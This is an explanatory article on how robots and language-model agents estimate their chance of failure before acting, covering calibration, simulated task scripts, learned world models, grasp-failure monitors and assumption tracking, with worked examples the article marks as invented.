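# Simulating an action before taking it: failure estimates, their assumptions, and what time pressure does to them

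## What is an agent asked to report before it acts?

A pre-execution self-assessment is a report that a robot or software agent makes before it starts a task. The agent estimates how likely it is to succeed, identifies where it may fail, and states the assumptions behind the estimate. The idea comes from robotics, and researchers have more recently applied it to language-model agents, programs in which a large language model plans a task and carries it out with software tools.

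Frasca, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Can You Do This?*, illustrate the idea with an imagined search for wounded people after a natural disaster. A rescuer asks a robot whether it will be able to enter a partly collapsed building. The robot says it can, because it has found an open path, and the rescuer sends it in. It later reports that it is trying to enter a room but the door will not open. The rescuer asks whether it can break the door open. The robot doubts that it can, so the rescuer tells it to look for a hole in the wall and drive through. The robot gets in, finds nobody, then returns and explains how it entered. The rescuer tells it to remember such holes in future.

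The robot's first answer, "yes", was correct, because there was an open path into the building. The mission still stalled at an inner door that nobody had asked about and the robot had not mentioned, and the rescuer could not have predicted this from the "yes" alone.

### Before, during and after

The conversation covers three kinds of assessment. Before the task (*a priori*), the robot predicts what it can do, which helps people decide whether to send it and in what role. During the task (*in situ*), it reports progress and any departures from the plan. Afterwards (*a posteriori*, or *post hoc*), it works out what happened and why, and corrects its future estimates. Frasca and colleagues took this division from a funding announcement by the US Office of Naval Research.

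That office later funded much of the work. Carnegie Mellon University's *Autonomous systems need to predict, monitor, judge their own performance* (2018) describes a five-year, $7.5 million programme at four universities to develop methods and metrics for machine self-assessment. Aaron Steinfeld, one of its researchers, complained at the time that robots were poor at predicting how well they would do, sensing whether a task was going well, and determining afterwards whether they had done it properly.

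*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same division to agents that repair computer code. It defines the estimate as P(agent succeeds on task *t* | *I*), where *I* is the information available when the estimate is requested. Before the work starts, *I* is a description of the fault and permission to read the code. During the work, it includes everything the agent has done so far, and estimates are requested at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. Afterwards, it includes the finished repair. A separate agent running on the same model makes the estimates, so "self" here means only that the two agents share a model.

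It is hard to define "before" for a language model, because the model may attempt a task while preparing its estimate. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, wanted advance estimates on short programming tasks. A model that reasons privately before answering could solve the task and then report on its own solution, so they switched that reasoning off. Kaddour and colleagues had a similar worry and barred their advance assessors from running any code. An agent that simulates its task first falls between estimating without an attempt and reporting after one. It tries the task, but only in a model of the environment, so the real environment is unchanged when it reports. This is the sense of "before" that matters to the person waiting for the report, because they can still cancel the action.

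### The storeroom errand

Consider a hospital robot. A nurse tells it to fetch a box of sterile dressings from a storeroom at the end of a corridor. The storeroom door may be locked, and the robot has no key. Its plan has five steps: drive to the storeroom, open the door, find the box, lift it, and carry it back. (All figures for this errand are invented.)

To assess the errand without leaving the ward, the robot needs a world model, which is any hand-written or learned model that predicts the environment's next state from its current state and an action. A very small one could be the rule that turning the handle opens an unlocked door and does nothing to a locked one. Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich's *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems* describes an agent's models as assumptions about how the environment works, how the agent's actions affect it, and how the sensors relate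 to it. The assumptions about sensors are easy to forget, but if the model wrongly assumes that the camera reads labels correctly, the robot can be confident and still bring back the wrong box.

A simulated run is one pass through the five steps inside the world model, with no effect on the real corridor. In one run, the door is locked and the errand ends at step two. In another, the door opens but the robot drops the box. Over many runs, the share that succeed estimates the chance of success, and the failed runs show which steps are likely to go wrong.

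A step often fails because a condition does not hold. A precondition must hold before an action can start, and an operating condition must stay true while the action is going on. Frasca and colleagues give the example of a script that lets a Nao, a small humanoid robot, dance. The robot's arms must be down and its head straight before it begins, and it must remain standing throughout. In the storeroom, the precondition for opening the door is that it is unlocked, and the operating condition for carrying the box back is a firm grip. A robot can check a precondition once, on the spot, but it has to keep watching an operating condition. When it reports beforehand, it can only predict that the grip will last.

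### What the report should contain

When its instructor asks, the Nao reports a 0.9 probability that it can dance. After one successful dance, the figure rises to 0.917. Frasca and colleagues acknowledge that they entered the 0.9 themselves and that the system tracks success rates without regard to surroundings, so it would give the same answer on a level floor as on a cluttered one.

*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) defines a robot's proficiency as the probability and extent to which it will accomplish a task within some time, across a given range of environments, and relative to the standards that apply. A claim that omits any of these is vague, so a probability alone is not enough. Gautam and colleagues distinguish proficiency at a goal in one setting from proficiency across a range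 of settings, and say an assessment should declare which it means. For example, a robot that has visited the storeroom only on weekday mornings has weak grounds for a claim about Sunday night.

For the errand, a useful report would have four parts:

- Probability of success: about 65%.
- Likely failure location: the door, where seven in ten of the expected failures occur.
- Expected duration: six minutes, if the door opens at the first try.
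- Assumptions: the corridor is clear, the dressings are on their usual shelf, and the door is unlocked three times in four, as in the past. The robot has checked none of this today.

The 65% is the product of the chances of the five steps, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded: 98% for the drive, 75% for the door, 95% each for finding and lifting the box, and 98% for the return. Most of the risk of failure comes from the door. If the nurse knows that it is open, the chance of success rises to 87%. If she knows that it is locked, the chance is zero. Neither case gives 65%, and she needs the list of assumptions to see that a glance at the door would give her a much better estimate.

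Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, distinguish whether a task is feasible from whether a particular agent would succeed at it. An errand is infeasible, however skilled the robot, if a door is locked and no key is available. If the box it has to carry is slippery, the errand is still feasible, but this robot may fail at it. A single probability combines these two sources of failure, which call for different remedies.

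Norton and colleagues add that uncertainty about an estimate is separate from the estimate itself. A robot may be quite certain that it will fail. It may also report 65% after a thousand trips or after none, and the nurse should give those two reports different weight. The fullest kind of self-assessment in their scheme explains the causes as well as giving numbers. Carnegie Mellon University's *Robot Self-Assesment (MURI)* likewise lists the ability to give a reason for accepting or refusing a task among the things a team member needs for effective delegation.

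### Act, ask, deliberate or refuse

Once it has the report, the agent can respond in four ways. It can act, setting off down the corridor. It can ask, for instance by calling the porter to find out whether the door is open or someone could bring a key. It can deliberate further by running more simulations or looking for a better plan, such as using a second storeroom on the floor below. Or it can refuse and explain why, so that the nurse can send somebody else. The choice depends on how bad a failed errand would be and how long the nurse can wait, since asking and deliberating both take time.

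Chen and colleagues count refusing a feasible task as an error, just as they do continuing with an infeasible one. If a test rewarded only refusals, an agent could pass by refusing everything. In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. The agent should report that this is impossible, but it should carry out the matching request that it can fulfil.

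The agent also doesn't have to make a final decision before it starts. Some of the tasks that Chen and colleagues built contain an obstacle that appears only after work has begun. Starting such a task may be sensible, but continuing after the obstacle appears would be a mistake. If a wasted trip would matter little to the nurse, the robot may as well drive to the storeroom and try the handle. But if she needs the dressings within ten minutes, a wasted trip could use up the time a porter would need to find the key.

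### Calibration, discrimination and overconfidence

All of this leans on the probability being a good one, and a probability can be good or bad in more than one way.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a robot is well calibrated, about 80% of the errands it gives an 80% chance of success will succeed. Overconfidence is the amount by which the average predicted success rate exceeds the actual rate. A robot that predicts 80% on average and succeeds 60% of the time is overconfident by 20 points. Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to the errands that will succeed than to those that will fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5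 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

These properties come apart surprisingly easily. Suppose that a robot runs 100 errands. Fifty are to a storeroom that the staff usually leave open, and 45 of these succeed. The other fifty are to a storeroom that they usually lock, and 5 succeed. Half of all the errands succeed. Four robots might describe their prospects like this:

| | Estimate, usually open | Estimate, usually locked | Well calibrated? | AUROC | Predicted minus actual |
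|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 50% | 50% | yes | 0.50 | 0 |
| Robot B | 90% | 10% | yes | 0.90 | 0 |
| Robot C | 95% | 65% | no | 0.90 | +30 points |
| Robot D | 55% | 45% | no | 0.90 | 0 |

Robot A is perfectly calibrated, because it reports a 50% chance of success every time and half of its errands succeed. But its estimates are useless for deciding which errands to send it on, because they are the same for the open storeroom and the locked one. The nurse can send it on all 100 errands and accept 50 failures, or send it on none. She can send robot B to just the open storeroom, accept 5 failures, and find a person with a key for the other errands. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) makes the same point about people judging whether a cell is of a particular type. If half the cells are of that type, someone who answers 50% for every cell has perfect calibration but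 the lowest possible score for resolution, which measures how much the judgments add beyond the overall frequency.

An agent can have an overconfidence of zero even when its individual estimates are wrong. Robot D underestimates its chance of success with the open storeroom and overestimates it with the locked one, and the two errors cancel in the average.

The Brier score, a popular summary figure, is the average squared gap between the estimate and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) calls it unsuitable as a pure measure of either calibration or discrimination because it rewards both together. Robots A and C have similar scores, 0.25 and 0.24, although A's estimates don't distinguish hard errands from easy ones, while C's distinguish them well but overstate its chances of success.

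Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that an agent can be well calibrated about each step of a task and still be wrong about the whole run. For example, if a storeroom door is open half the time, and so is the cupboard inside that holds the dressings, an agent is right to give each a 50% chance of being open. Multiplying the two gives a 25% chance that both are open, but if one caretaker always locks both or neither, the true figure is 50%. The multiplication in the nurse's report avoided this error only because each step's chance was estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps were done.

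Poor calibration is the easier of the two faults to repair. Someone with a record of past errands can relabel robot C's 95% as 90% and its 65% as 10%, which makes its estimates match robot B's. This doesn't change the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the estimates. The same record can't fix robot A, because it gives the same estimate for every errand and relabeling that estimate can't distinguish one errand from another.

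## How can a robot simulate an instructed task and find where it will fail?

The nurse's report in the storeroom example used invented figures. A real robot needs a source for its figures and a description of the errand that it can simulate without moving. Frasca and Scheutz (2022), in *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance*, built a system that provides both for tasks a programmer has written out as steps. When a person asks about a task, the robot simulates it several times and reports how likely it is to succeed, which step is most likely to fail and how long the task should take.

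### Writing a task as a script

The smallest units are primitive actions, such as driving to a table or picking up a screw. The programmer describes each one with four sets of conditions. Two of them, preconditions and operating conditions, work as they did for the dancing Nao. Success conditions are what should be true once the action has worked, and failure conditions are the states the robot may end up in if it hasn't. When a robot pours from a cup, for example, the cup must be full beforehand, stay in the robot's grip throughout, and should be empty afterwards. "Full" can't be an operating condition, because the cup stops being full as soon as pouring starts.

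An action script is a sequence of primitives, conditional jumps ("if this is true, go to step five") and other scripts. For example, a script for filling a parts tray can contain a script for fetching a screw, which contains steps for driving and picking up. Each script has its own four sets of conditions.

The robot estimates the probabilities from experience. Whenever it performs a primitive, it records which preconditions held, which success conditions came true and how long the action took. If it has tried to pick up a gear 25 times and ended up holding it 20 times, it puts the probability of success at 80%.

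Frasca and Scheutz record only the facts that appear in an action's conditions. A more standard model would record how every complete state of the world leads to every other, but 20 true-or-false facts already give about a million states, most of which the robot would never visit. Recording only the facts in the conditions takes far less data and lets the robot assess actions in situations it has never encountered. If somebody removes all the small gears from the workplace, the estimate for fetching a large gear still applies, because small gears aren't in that action's conditions. The drawback is that the estimate doesn't account for relevant facts that the programmer left out of the conditions.

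### Multiplying the steps

For a plain sequence of steps, the probability of success is a product:

P(script succeeds) = P(step 1 succeeds | its preconditions hold) × … × P(step *n* succeeds | its preconditions hold)

Small risks at each step add up over a task. If each step works 95% of the time, a ten-step task succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and a twenty-step task about 36%. For a ten-step task to succeed 90% of the time, each step has to work about 99% of the time. The task's expected duration is the sum of the expected durations of its steps.

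The formula uses each step's record without adjustment once the step's listed preconditions hold. If one caretaker locks two doors at the same time, and no condition in the script mentions him, the product treats the doors as independent, which is the error Lin and colleagues warned about.

The robot also needs a probability of success for actions it has never tried. In the 2020 version of the system, Frasca and colleagues set this to 0.5 for each untried primitive. The Nao's dance has seven steps, so a robot that had tried none of them, and had no estimate for the dance as a whole, would put its chance of success at 0.5⁷, which is under 1%. That estimate mostly reflects how many steps the programmer split the dance into and is little guide to whether the robot can dance. Frasca and Scheutz recommend training the robot on its actions first, and they warn that an untrained system's estimates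 can be very inaccurate.

### What happens in a simulated run

The 2022 system adds a procedure called Simulate, which takes an action and a starting state and works like this:

1. It checks the action's preconditions against the simulated state. If one is missing, the run fails there.
2. If the action is a primitive, the procedure draws a duration and an outcome at random, in proportion to the robot's past results.
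3. If the action is a script, the procedure calls itself on each step in turn, passing the state along, and stops if a step fails.
4. It updates the simulated state by adding the new facts and deleting any that contradict them. After a successful drive, for instance, the robot is at the assembly table and no longer at the door.
5. It returns success or failure, the time taken, the final state and a record of every action in the run.

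As in the storeroom errand, the robot repeats the simulation several times and counts how many runs succeed and how many fail at each location. It can also use the final states of the failed runs to predict what situation a failure would probably leave it in, which matters to whoever has to retrieve it.

This procedure does not check operating conditions separately. If the robot tends to lose its grip while carrying things, the simulation reflects this only through the carrying action's past failure rate.

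Frasca and Scheutz run the simulations when somebody asks, instead of storing a success rate for every script. A stored rate would go out of date each time the robot gained experience with any action in the script. The robot may also have just put together a plan that nobody has tried, which would have no stored rate.

### The dropped caddy

The robot needs a simulation because a mistake in one step may not cause a failure until a later one. The chance of failing at a given step is therefore not always the chance that all earlier steps succeed multiplied by the chance that this one fails. Frasca and Scheutz give the example of a robot that must pick up a caddy (a tray for carrying parts), drive to an assembly table and put the caddy down there. If the caddy slips out of the gripper during the pick-up, the robot still drives to the table as planned, because driving doesn't require it to be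 holding anything. It fails only when it tries to put down the missing caddy.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Say the caddy slips in 10% of pick-ups, the drive fails 2% of the time, and putting the caddy down fails 5% of the time when the robot is holding it.

| Where the run ends | By multiplication | If the robot carries on after a slip |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-up | 10.0% | 0% |
| Drive | 1.8% | 2.0% |
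| Put-down | 4.4% | 14.2% |
| Task completed | 83.8% | 83.8% |

Both methods give the same chance of success here, but multiplication attributes most of the failures to the wrong table. The two estimates can also differ. For example, the pick-up is also supposed to leave the arm raised, but no later step requires this. If the arm stays down in 5% of pick-ups, multiplication counts those runs as failures and its estimate drops to 79.6%. The other method lets those runs continue, and they can still succeed, so its estimate stays at 83.8%.

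As printed, however, the Simulate procedure would end the run at the pick-up. It marks a primitive as failed whenever the sampled outcome misses the success conditions, and the enclosing script stops at the first failed step. To reproduce the caddy example, the simulation has to continue past a missed success condition and stop at the next unmet precondition.

The example also shows that the step where a run fails isn't always the step to fix. Someone who hears only that the robot will probably fail at the put-down might move the table, when the problem is the grip. The record of actions and the final state, in which the robot is at the table but not holding the caddy, point to the pick-up.

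### The FetchIt trial

Frasca and Scheutz tested the system on FetchIt, a challenge from a 2019 robotics conference. A wheeled robot with one arm has to collect two screws, two gears and the two halves of a gearbox from tables around an arena, put them in a caddy, and deliver the caddy to an inspection table. The tables leave a working area of two metres by two, which is tight for a robot whose base is 56 centimetres across. The robot had a map and knew each object's shape, size and colour. Frasca and Scheutz also assumed that nothing else moved, that no obstacles lay in the way and that the lighting was adequate.

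For training, the robot tried to fetch each object 25 times and then to assemble a complete caddy 25 times. It practiced the fetches separately because an assembly that failed early would give it no practice with the later objects. The experimenters then asked it to predict its performance on two tasks, fetching a large gear and assembling a caddy. For each task the robot ran 15 simulations and then made 15 real attempts.

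Frasca and Scheutz report that on the fetching task, the robot accurately predicted its success rate and correctly identified picking up the gear as the step most likely to fail. The failure point was fairly easy to predict, because every run, simulated or real, either failed at the pick-up or succeeded. The assembly task could fail at seven points, the six fetches and the final delivery, and its simulated failures mostly resembled the real ones.

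To compare predicted and actual durations, Frasca and Scheutz used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution stands in for another:

D(P‖Q) = ∫ p(t) ln[p(t) / q(t)] dt

Here p(t) is the probability of a duration *t* in the real runs, and q(t) is its probability in the simulated ones. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. It was about 0.3 for fetching and 4.9 for assembling. If both distributions were bell curves of equal width, a divergence of 0.3 would put their averages about 0.8 standard deviations apart, and 4.9 would put them about 3.1 apart. Under that assumption, the simulations predicted fetching times decently but almost never produced the duration of a typical real assembly.

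Frasca and Scheutz attribute the larger figure to the larger number of actions, but this is probably only part of the reason. Assuming the same bell curves and independent steps, seven stages each as far off as the fetch would give a divergence of about 2. The measure also becomes very large when the simulations gave almost no probability to a few of the real durations, which can easily happen with 15 runs.

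The success rates are based on equally few runs. If a robot truly succeeds 80% of the time, about nine in ten sets of 15 runs will have between 10 and 14 successes, or 67% to 93%. So a close match between 15 simulated runs and 15 real ones is encouraging, but it can't show that the estimate is accurate to within a few percentage points.

### A failure that the script left out

During the real assemblies, the robot failed in a way the simulations had not predicted. It had to pick up the finished caddy to deliver it, but its motion planner, the software that works out a path for the arm, could not find one.

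Frasca and Scheutz expect more training data to cover such cases, and it would certainly help. Simulate draws its outcomes from the robot's past results, so it can't produce a kind of failure that has never occurred, however many simulations the robot runs. Training can easily miss rare failures. A failure that occurs 5% of the time has a 28% chance of not appearing in 25 attempts, and any assembly that broke down before the delivery didn't test the delivery.

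But more data would only give the robot the right average. Whether the arm can reach a caddy presumably depends on exactly where the robot has parked and how the caddy is standing, and the script records only that the caddy is reachable. After a thousand more deliveries, the robot could learn that planning fails one time in twenty. It would then report that risk every time, even when the caddy is plainly out of reach. Robot A had the same problem with the two storerooms.

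*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) splits the probability of success into two factors. The first is the chance that a sequence of skills would satisfy the instruction in principle, and the second is the chance that the robot can physically carry out the sequence from where it is now. The second factor depends on the exact movement settings passed to each skill. A plan that is right in principle can still fail because of the limits of the arm or the geometry of the objects. To estimate the second factor, the robot therefore needs a model of space and movement as well as a list of facts.

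Many newer robots have no script, which is a more basic difficulty than keeping track of the conditions their models take for granted.

### Robots without scripts

A learned policy is a neural network, usually trained on demonstrations, that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, typically in short bursts called action chunks. Nobody has listed its preconditions, so Simulate has nothing to check.

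Researchers therefore use world models that are learned too. Many of these are video generators, which use images instead of lists of facts. They take the current camera images and a planned movement and produce the images that should follow. The policy can then choose its next movement from the generated images, and the process repeats until the task ends. A person or another AI model watches the video of this simulated run and judges whether the robot did the task.

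Such models can be good at comparing whole policies. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) found that predicted success rates correlated strongly with real ones when the researchers changed the background or added distracting objects. The researchers also found unsafe behaviour in the simulator and reproduced some of it on real robots. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested each of six policies on the same 90 sessions. Its world model generated videos from the first image and the policy's movements, and GPT-5 judged the videos. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983.

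That correlation is impressive, but the nurse wants to know about one errand. The correlation is based on only six data points, each averaged over 90 sessions, so errors in single sessions can cancel out. It also ignores constant bias, so a world model that overrated every policy by 20 points could still have a correlation of 1. On single attempts, *WorldLine* (2026) predicted success or failure from the first image and the planned movements with 74% accuracy, and three rival systems scored between 71% and 73%. The two papers used different tasks and models, so the gap between their results is not exact, but predicting a single run is clearly much harder than ranking policies.

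### World models that expect success

These models tend to err by predicting success. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), a test of robot world models, a robot tried to lift a milk carton and failed, but the world model, given the same movements, generated a flawless video of the carton rising. This is probably because the training videos mostly showed robots succeeding. *DreamTrue* (2026) found the same tendency in its baseline model, which showed completed tasks after failed grasps. The error was worst for policies that rarely succeed. On the line fitted to the baseline's results, a policy that never succeeded would get a predicted success rate of about 9%.

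Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, took successful demonstrations of simulated tasks and altered the movements, for example by loosening the grip, releasing the object too early or overshooting on the approach. They ran each altered attempt in a physics simulator to see whether it failed, rather than assuming it would. One group of tasks produced 484 failures and 1,196 successes. They then had a released world model rate each attempt between 0 and 1.

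The model rated 79% of the failures above 0.5, which alone might be a calibration problem. Its AUROC of 0.497 is more serious, because it is no better than guessing and relabelling could not fix it.

Xu and colleagues then trained the model further on the original data and other altered attempts, both failed and successful. The share of failures rated above 0.5 fell to 30%, and the AUROC rose to 0.743. But the model wrongly rated 38% of successful attempts as failures, compared with 31% for a version that had the same amount of extra training on the original data only. In a second set of tasks, where the same network also controls the robot, one version of the training reduced the robot's success at opening a drawer from 28 out of 30 attempts to 17.

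A model can miss few failures simply by giving nearly everything a low score, as one result in the paper shows. On a group of tasks called LIBERO-10, the model rated only 2.5% of failures above 0.5, but it also rated over 99% of successes as failures. Its AUROC was still close to 0.5.

Researchers disagree somewhat about which failures are worth training on. *VLAW* (2026) found that models tuned only on expert demonstrations were too optimistic, and that adding the policy's own attempts, including failures, largely corrected this. Xu and colleagues compared training on altered demonstrations with training on the policy's own failures, using equal numbers of failures per task and the same training budget. The model rated successes higher than failures by an average of 0.124 after training on altered demonstrations, but by only 0.014 after training on the policy's own failures. Their explanation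 is that the model needs to see different movements from the same starting point lead to different results, because with only one movement per situation, it can fit the training data without learning what any other movement would have done. That seems plausible to me, but the two papers used different measures and different tasks, so the question is still open.

### Where learned models put the failure

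An instructor who wants to prevent a failure also needs to know which step will fail. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven learned world models predict this. In their main experiments, they ran five policies on 20 two-armed tasks in RoboTwin, a conventional physics simulator, with 50 attempts per policy on each task. They also ran the same policies from the same starting scenes inside each world model, and human experts labelled the stage at which each failed attempt went wrong.

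For each stage, they then checked whether the policies that failed there most often in RoboTwin also did so in the world model. The average correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.10, so there was essentially no relationship. Chance variation between runs can't explain this, because two runs of RoboTwin had a correlation of 0.90. Even the model that best predicted which policies succeed, with a correlation of 0.60, had a correlation of only 0.05 for the stage of failure.

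When one policy had to arrange blocks by size in RoboTwin, it failed in 66% of its attempts while grasping the small block and in 16% while placing a block. In one of the world models, these figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on that model would have worked on placing, even though the main problem was grasping.

Zhang and colleagues also found 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes in which a policy's success rate differed sharply, and tested whether the world models reproduced the difference. The models understated it in 95% of the comparisons. In one pair, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

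These results compare learned models with a physics simulator, so they don't show how well either matches a real robot. They also cover a limited set of policies and tasks. Still, they suggest that a video generator is unlikely to produce the same kind of report as a hand-written script. The script at least identifies the steps, and in the FetchIt trial it mostly identified the right ones.

### Checking one grasp at a time

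Narrower predictions give better results. In *ContactGuard*, Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi (2026) built a monitor that predicts only whether a robot's upcoming grasp will fail. When the policy's planned movements include closing the gripper, the monitor runs its simulation half a second before the gripper closes, while the robot can still stop before touching the object.

The monitor compresses the images from three cameras into 384 numbers and predicts how those numbers, rather than the video itself, will change over the next second if the robot carries out its planned movements. The prediction extends to half a second after the gripper closes. A simple statistical classifier then turns the predicted numbers into a probability of failure, and the robot aborts if that probability is above a set threshold. The predictive model learned from unlabelled robot recordings, so only the classifier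 needed labelled examples, about 250 grasp attempts for each task.

Zheng and colleagues tested it in 50 live runs on each of four tasks. Normally, if the robot aborts a grasp, no one learns whether it would have failed, so they had the robot pause for five seconds with its gripper open and then carry on. This let them compare every warning with an actual outcome.

| Object | AUROC using current images only | AUROC using images and planned movements, no simulation | AUROC with simulation |
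|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.829 | 0.875 | 0.960 |
| Box | 0.843 | 0.963 | 0.966 |
| Pencil | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.930 |
| Towel | 0.862 | 0.898 | 0.904 |

Simulation scored highest on every task. It beat a classifier given the same images and planned movements by a wide margin for the cup and the pencil. For the box and the towel, the difference was under 0.01, which is too small to mean much with 50 runs.

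The scores also don't show that the monitor made different kinds of mistake with different objects. With the box, it caught every failure but would have stopped a quarter of the grasps that were going to succeed. With the towel, it rarely stopped a good grasp but missed about a quarter of the failures. Which is better depends on whether a false alarm does more harm than a dropped object.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the monitor was responding to the planned movement and not just to a risky-looking scene by keeping the images from successful attempts and swapping in movements from failed ones. The predicted chance of failure rose in 64% to 94% of cases, depending on the task. The monitor's whole check takes about 22 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card, short enough to fit between two of the robot's control steps.

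The monitor achieves this accuracy by looking only a very short way ahead. A nurse can't use it to find out, before the robot leaves the ward, whether the robot will come back with the dressings. It can only stop a bad grasp once the robot is at the shelf, and it can't retry afterwards. *Foresight* (2026) looks further ahead. Before each new chunk of movement, it uses a world model's internal predictions to score whether a task with several subgoals will eventually fail.

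A robot can also estimate its chance of success without simulating anything. In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) measure how closely the current situation resembles those in successful demonstrations, then convert that measure into a probability using attempts with known outcomes. Their definition includes both an estimate made from the first image alone, before the robot moves, and estimates updated as it works. They emphasize the later estimates because many failures become visible only after the robot starts.

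## How can a failure estimate state the assumptions it rests on?

Take the storeroom errand again, with rounder invented numbers. If the door is unlocked, the hospital robot brings back the dressings 80% of the time. If the door is locked, it always fails. The door is unlocked 75% of the time. The overall chance of success is:

P(success) = P(success | unlocked) × P(unlocked) + P(success | locked) × P(locked) = 0.80 × 0.75 + 0 × 0.25 = 0.60

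The robot could tell the nurse that it has a 60% chance of success, or it could tell her that its chance is 80% if the door is unlocked and zero if it is locked, that the door is unlocked about three times in four, and that it hasn't checked today. Both reports are true and well calibrated over many errands, but the longer one is much more useful to the nurse.

For one thing, she can adjust it to what she knows, even if she isn't certain about the door. If it's Sunday, and she knows the door is unlocked only 30% of the time on Sundays, the chance is 24%. She couldn't correct a bare "60%" this way.

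She also needs the longer report to decide what to do after a failure. A second robot that has a key but drops the box on 40% of its trips would also report 60%. If both robots fail once and nobody sees why, the second robot still has a 60% chance on its next try, provided its drops are independent. For the robot without a key, a failure is evidence that the door is locked. Out of 100 first attempts, it fails 25 times because of the lock and 15 times for other reasons. After a failure, the chance that the door is unlocked therefore falls to 15/40, or 37.5%, and the chance that a second trip succeeds is 0.375 × 0.80, or 30%.

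When the robot has no record of how often the door is unlocked, any overall figure would depend on a made-up number. The robot would do better to report only "80% if the door is unlocked".

A robot can't report every combination of conditions, since ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways. It can pick out the conditions that matter most by calculating how much confirming each one would raise its estimated chance of success. Confirming that the door is unlocked raises the estimate from 60% to 80%. Confirming that a lift is working, when it works 99% of the time, raises it only to 60.6%, so the robot doesn't need to tell the nurse about the lift.

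### Assumption-alignment tracking

In the errand, somebody had already noticed that the door mattered. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, describe a way to go from a list of assumptions to a probability of success. They argue that it is very hard to measure how difficult an environment is for a robot, but that a robot's decision-making programs all rely on assumptions, and many of these can be checked. The method works like this:

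1. The designers list what each program assumes. A mapping program, for example, may assume that the camera images are up to date and that every obstacle is visible.
2. For each assumption, they write an alignment checker, a small program that uses the robot's observations to judge how well the assumption holds. They also write a few progress checkers, which measure how the task is going, such as the robot's average speed so far.
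3. The robot runs the checkers over and over. It smooths the alignment readings by mixing 70% of each new reading with 30% of the previous average, and it keeps them all as a record called the alignment profile.
4. The planner works out how long the rest of the task would take if every assumption held.
5. The robot looks through its past runs for the moments when the checkers gave the most similar readings. These are the "nearest neighbours". For each one, it knows the ratio of the time the rest of that run took to the time the planner had expected.
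6. It multiplies the planner's current figure by each of these ratios and adds the time already spent. This gives several predicted finishing times, and closer neighbours get more weight. The robot compares them with a performance standard, in this case a time limit. The share of the weight that falls within the limit is its probability of success.

Suppose the planner estimates six minutes for the errand and the nurse allows ten. When all the readings are normal, the four nearest neighbours have ratios of 1.1, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.0, with weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The predicted times are 6.6, 7.8, 9 and 12 minutes, so the chance of success is 90%. If the camera lens is smeared, the robot finds different neighbours. With ratios of 1.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 3.0 and the same weights, only the first predicted time (8.4 minutes) is within the limit, and the chance drops to 40%.

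The robot can also list which checkers found a problem, so it can give at least some of the reasons for its probability. It could presumably produce the conditional report that the nurse wanted by repeating the search with the door's reading set to "unlocked" and then to "locked". Cao and colleagues didn't try this, and they leave the use of tracked assumptions in explanations to future work.

### How well the tracking worked

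Cao and colleagues tested the method on three systems. In a simulated navigation task, a robot had to reach its charger within a time limit, using an overhead camera that covered the whole area. They added noise or distortion to the camera image, made the wheels drift and changed the robot's speed. They ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes, trained the predictor on two of the mazes and tested it on the other two.

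The second system was a simulated robot moving around a grid that might differ from the one assumed in its plan, for example in its walls or in how reliably the robot's moves worked. The predictor was trained on cases with at most one such difference and tested on cases with two. The third system was a real Sawyer robot arm that had five minutes to arrange nine blocks on a table. It did 30 training runs and 30 test runs, and the experimenters altered the camera settings in 20 of each.

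In the navigation task, runs in which the checkers found more violations took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four mazes. On all three systems, the predictor gave clearly higher probabilities of success to runs that succeeded, and by the halfway point it distinguished them well from runs that failed. Early on, alignment checkers did better than progress checkers because there was little progress to measure.

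The predictor became accurate much later on the grid than on the other two systems. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the sensors. The overhead cameras showed the whole scene at once, but the robot on the grid could sense only the squares next to it and had to move around before it could test its assumptions. Similarly, the hospital robot can check its camera and gripper before leaving the ward, but it can't check its most important assumption because it can't see the storeroom door from there.

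The experimenters also changed the conditions in the middle of some runs. When they added camera noise that resembled the training data, the alignment checkers noticed at once and the predicted chance of success dropped. Three other cases went less well:

- *Damage outside past experience.* The experimenters made the wheels drift so badly that the robot drove in circles. The checkers detected the problem, but the drift was more than twice as strong as any in the training runs. The robot went on predicting success for a long time.
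- *A broken checker.* For the first minute, a person moved each block away just as the Sawyer arm reached for it. The checker that should have noticed objects moving didn't work properly, so the predictor that used only alignment checkers expected success. The one that used progress checkers realised within about 40 seconds that the arm was getting nowhere.
- *A missing checker.* The robot on the grid began hitting a new wall repeatedly after step 29. None of its alignment checkers tested for collisions, and the predictor that relied on them didn't react until step 36.

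Progress checkers helped in the last two cases because they measure results, regardless of what caused them. But they can't help with a report the robot makes before it starts, because there is no progress to measure yet.

### Judging whether to trust the estimate

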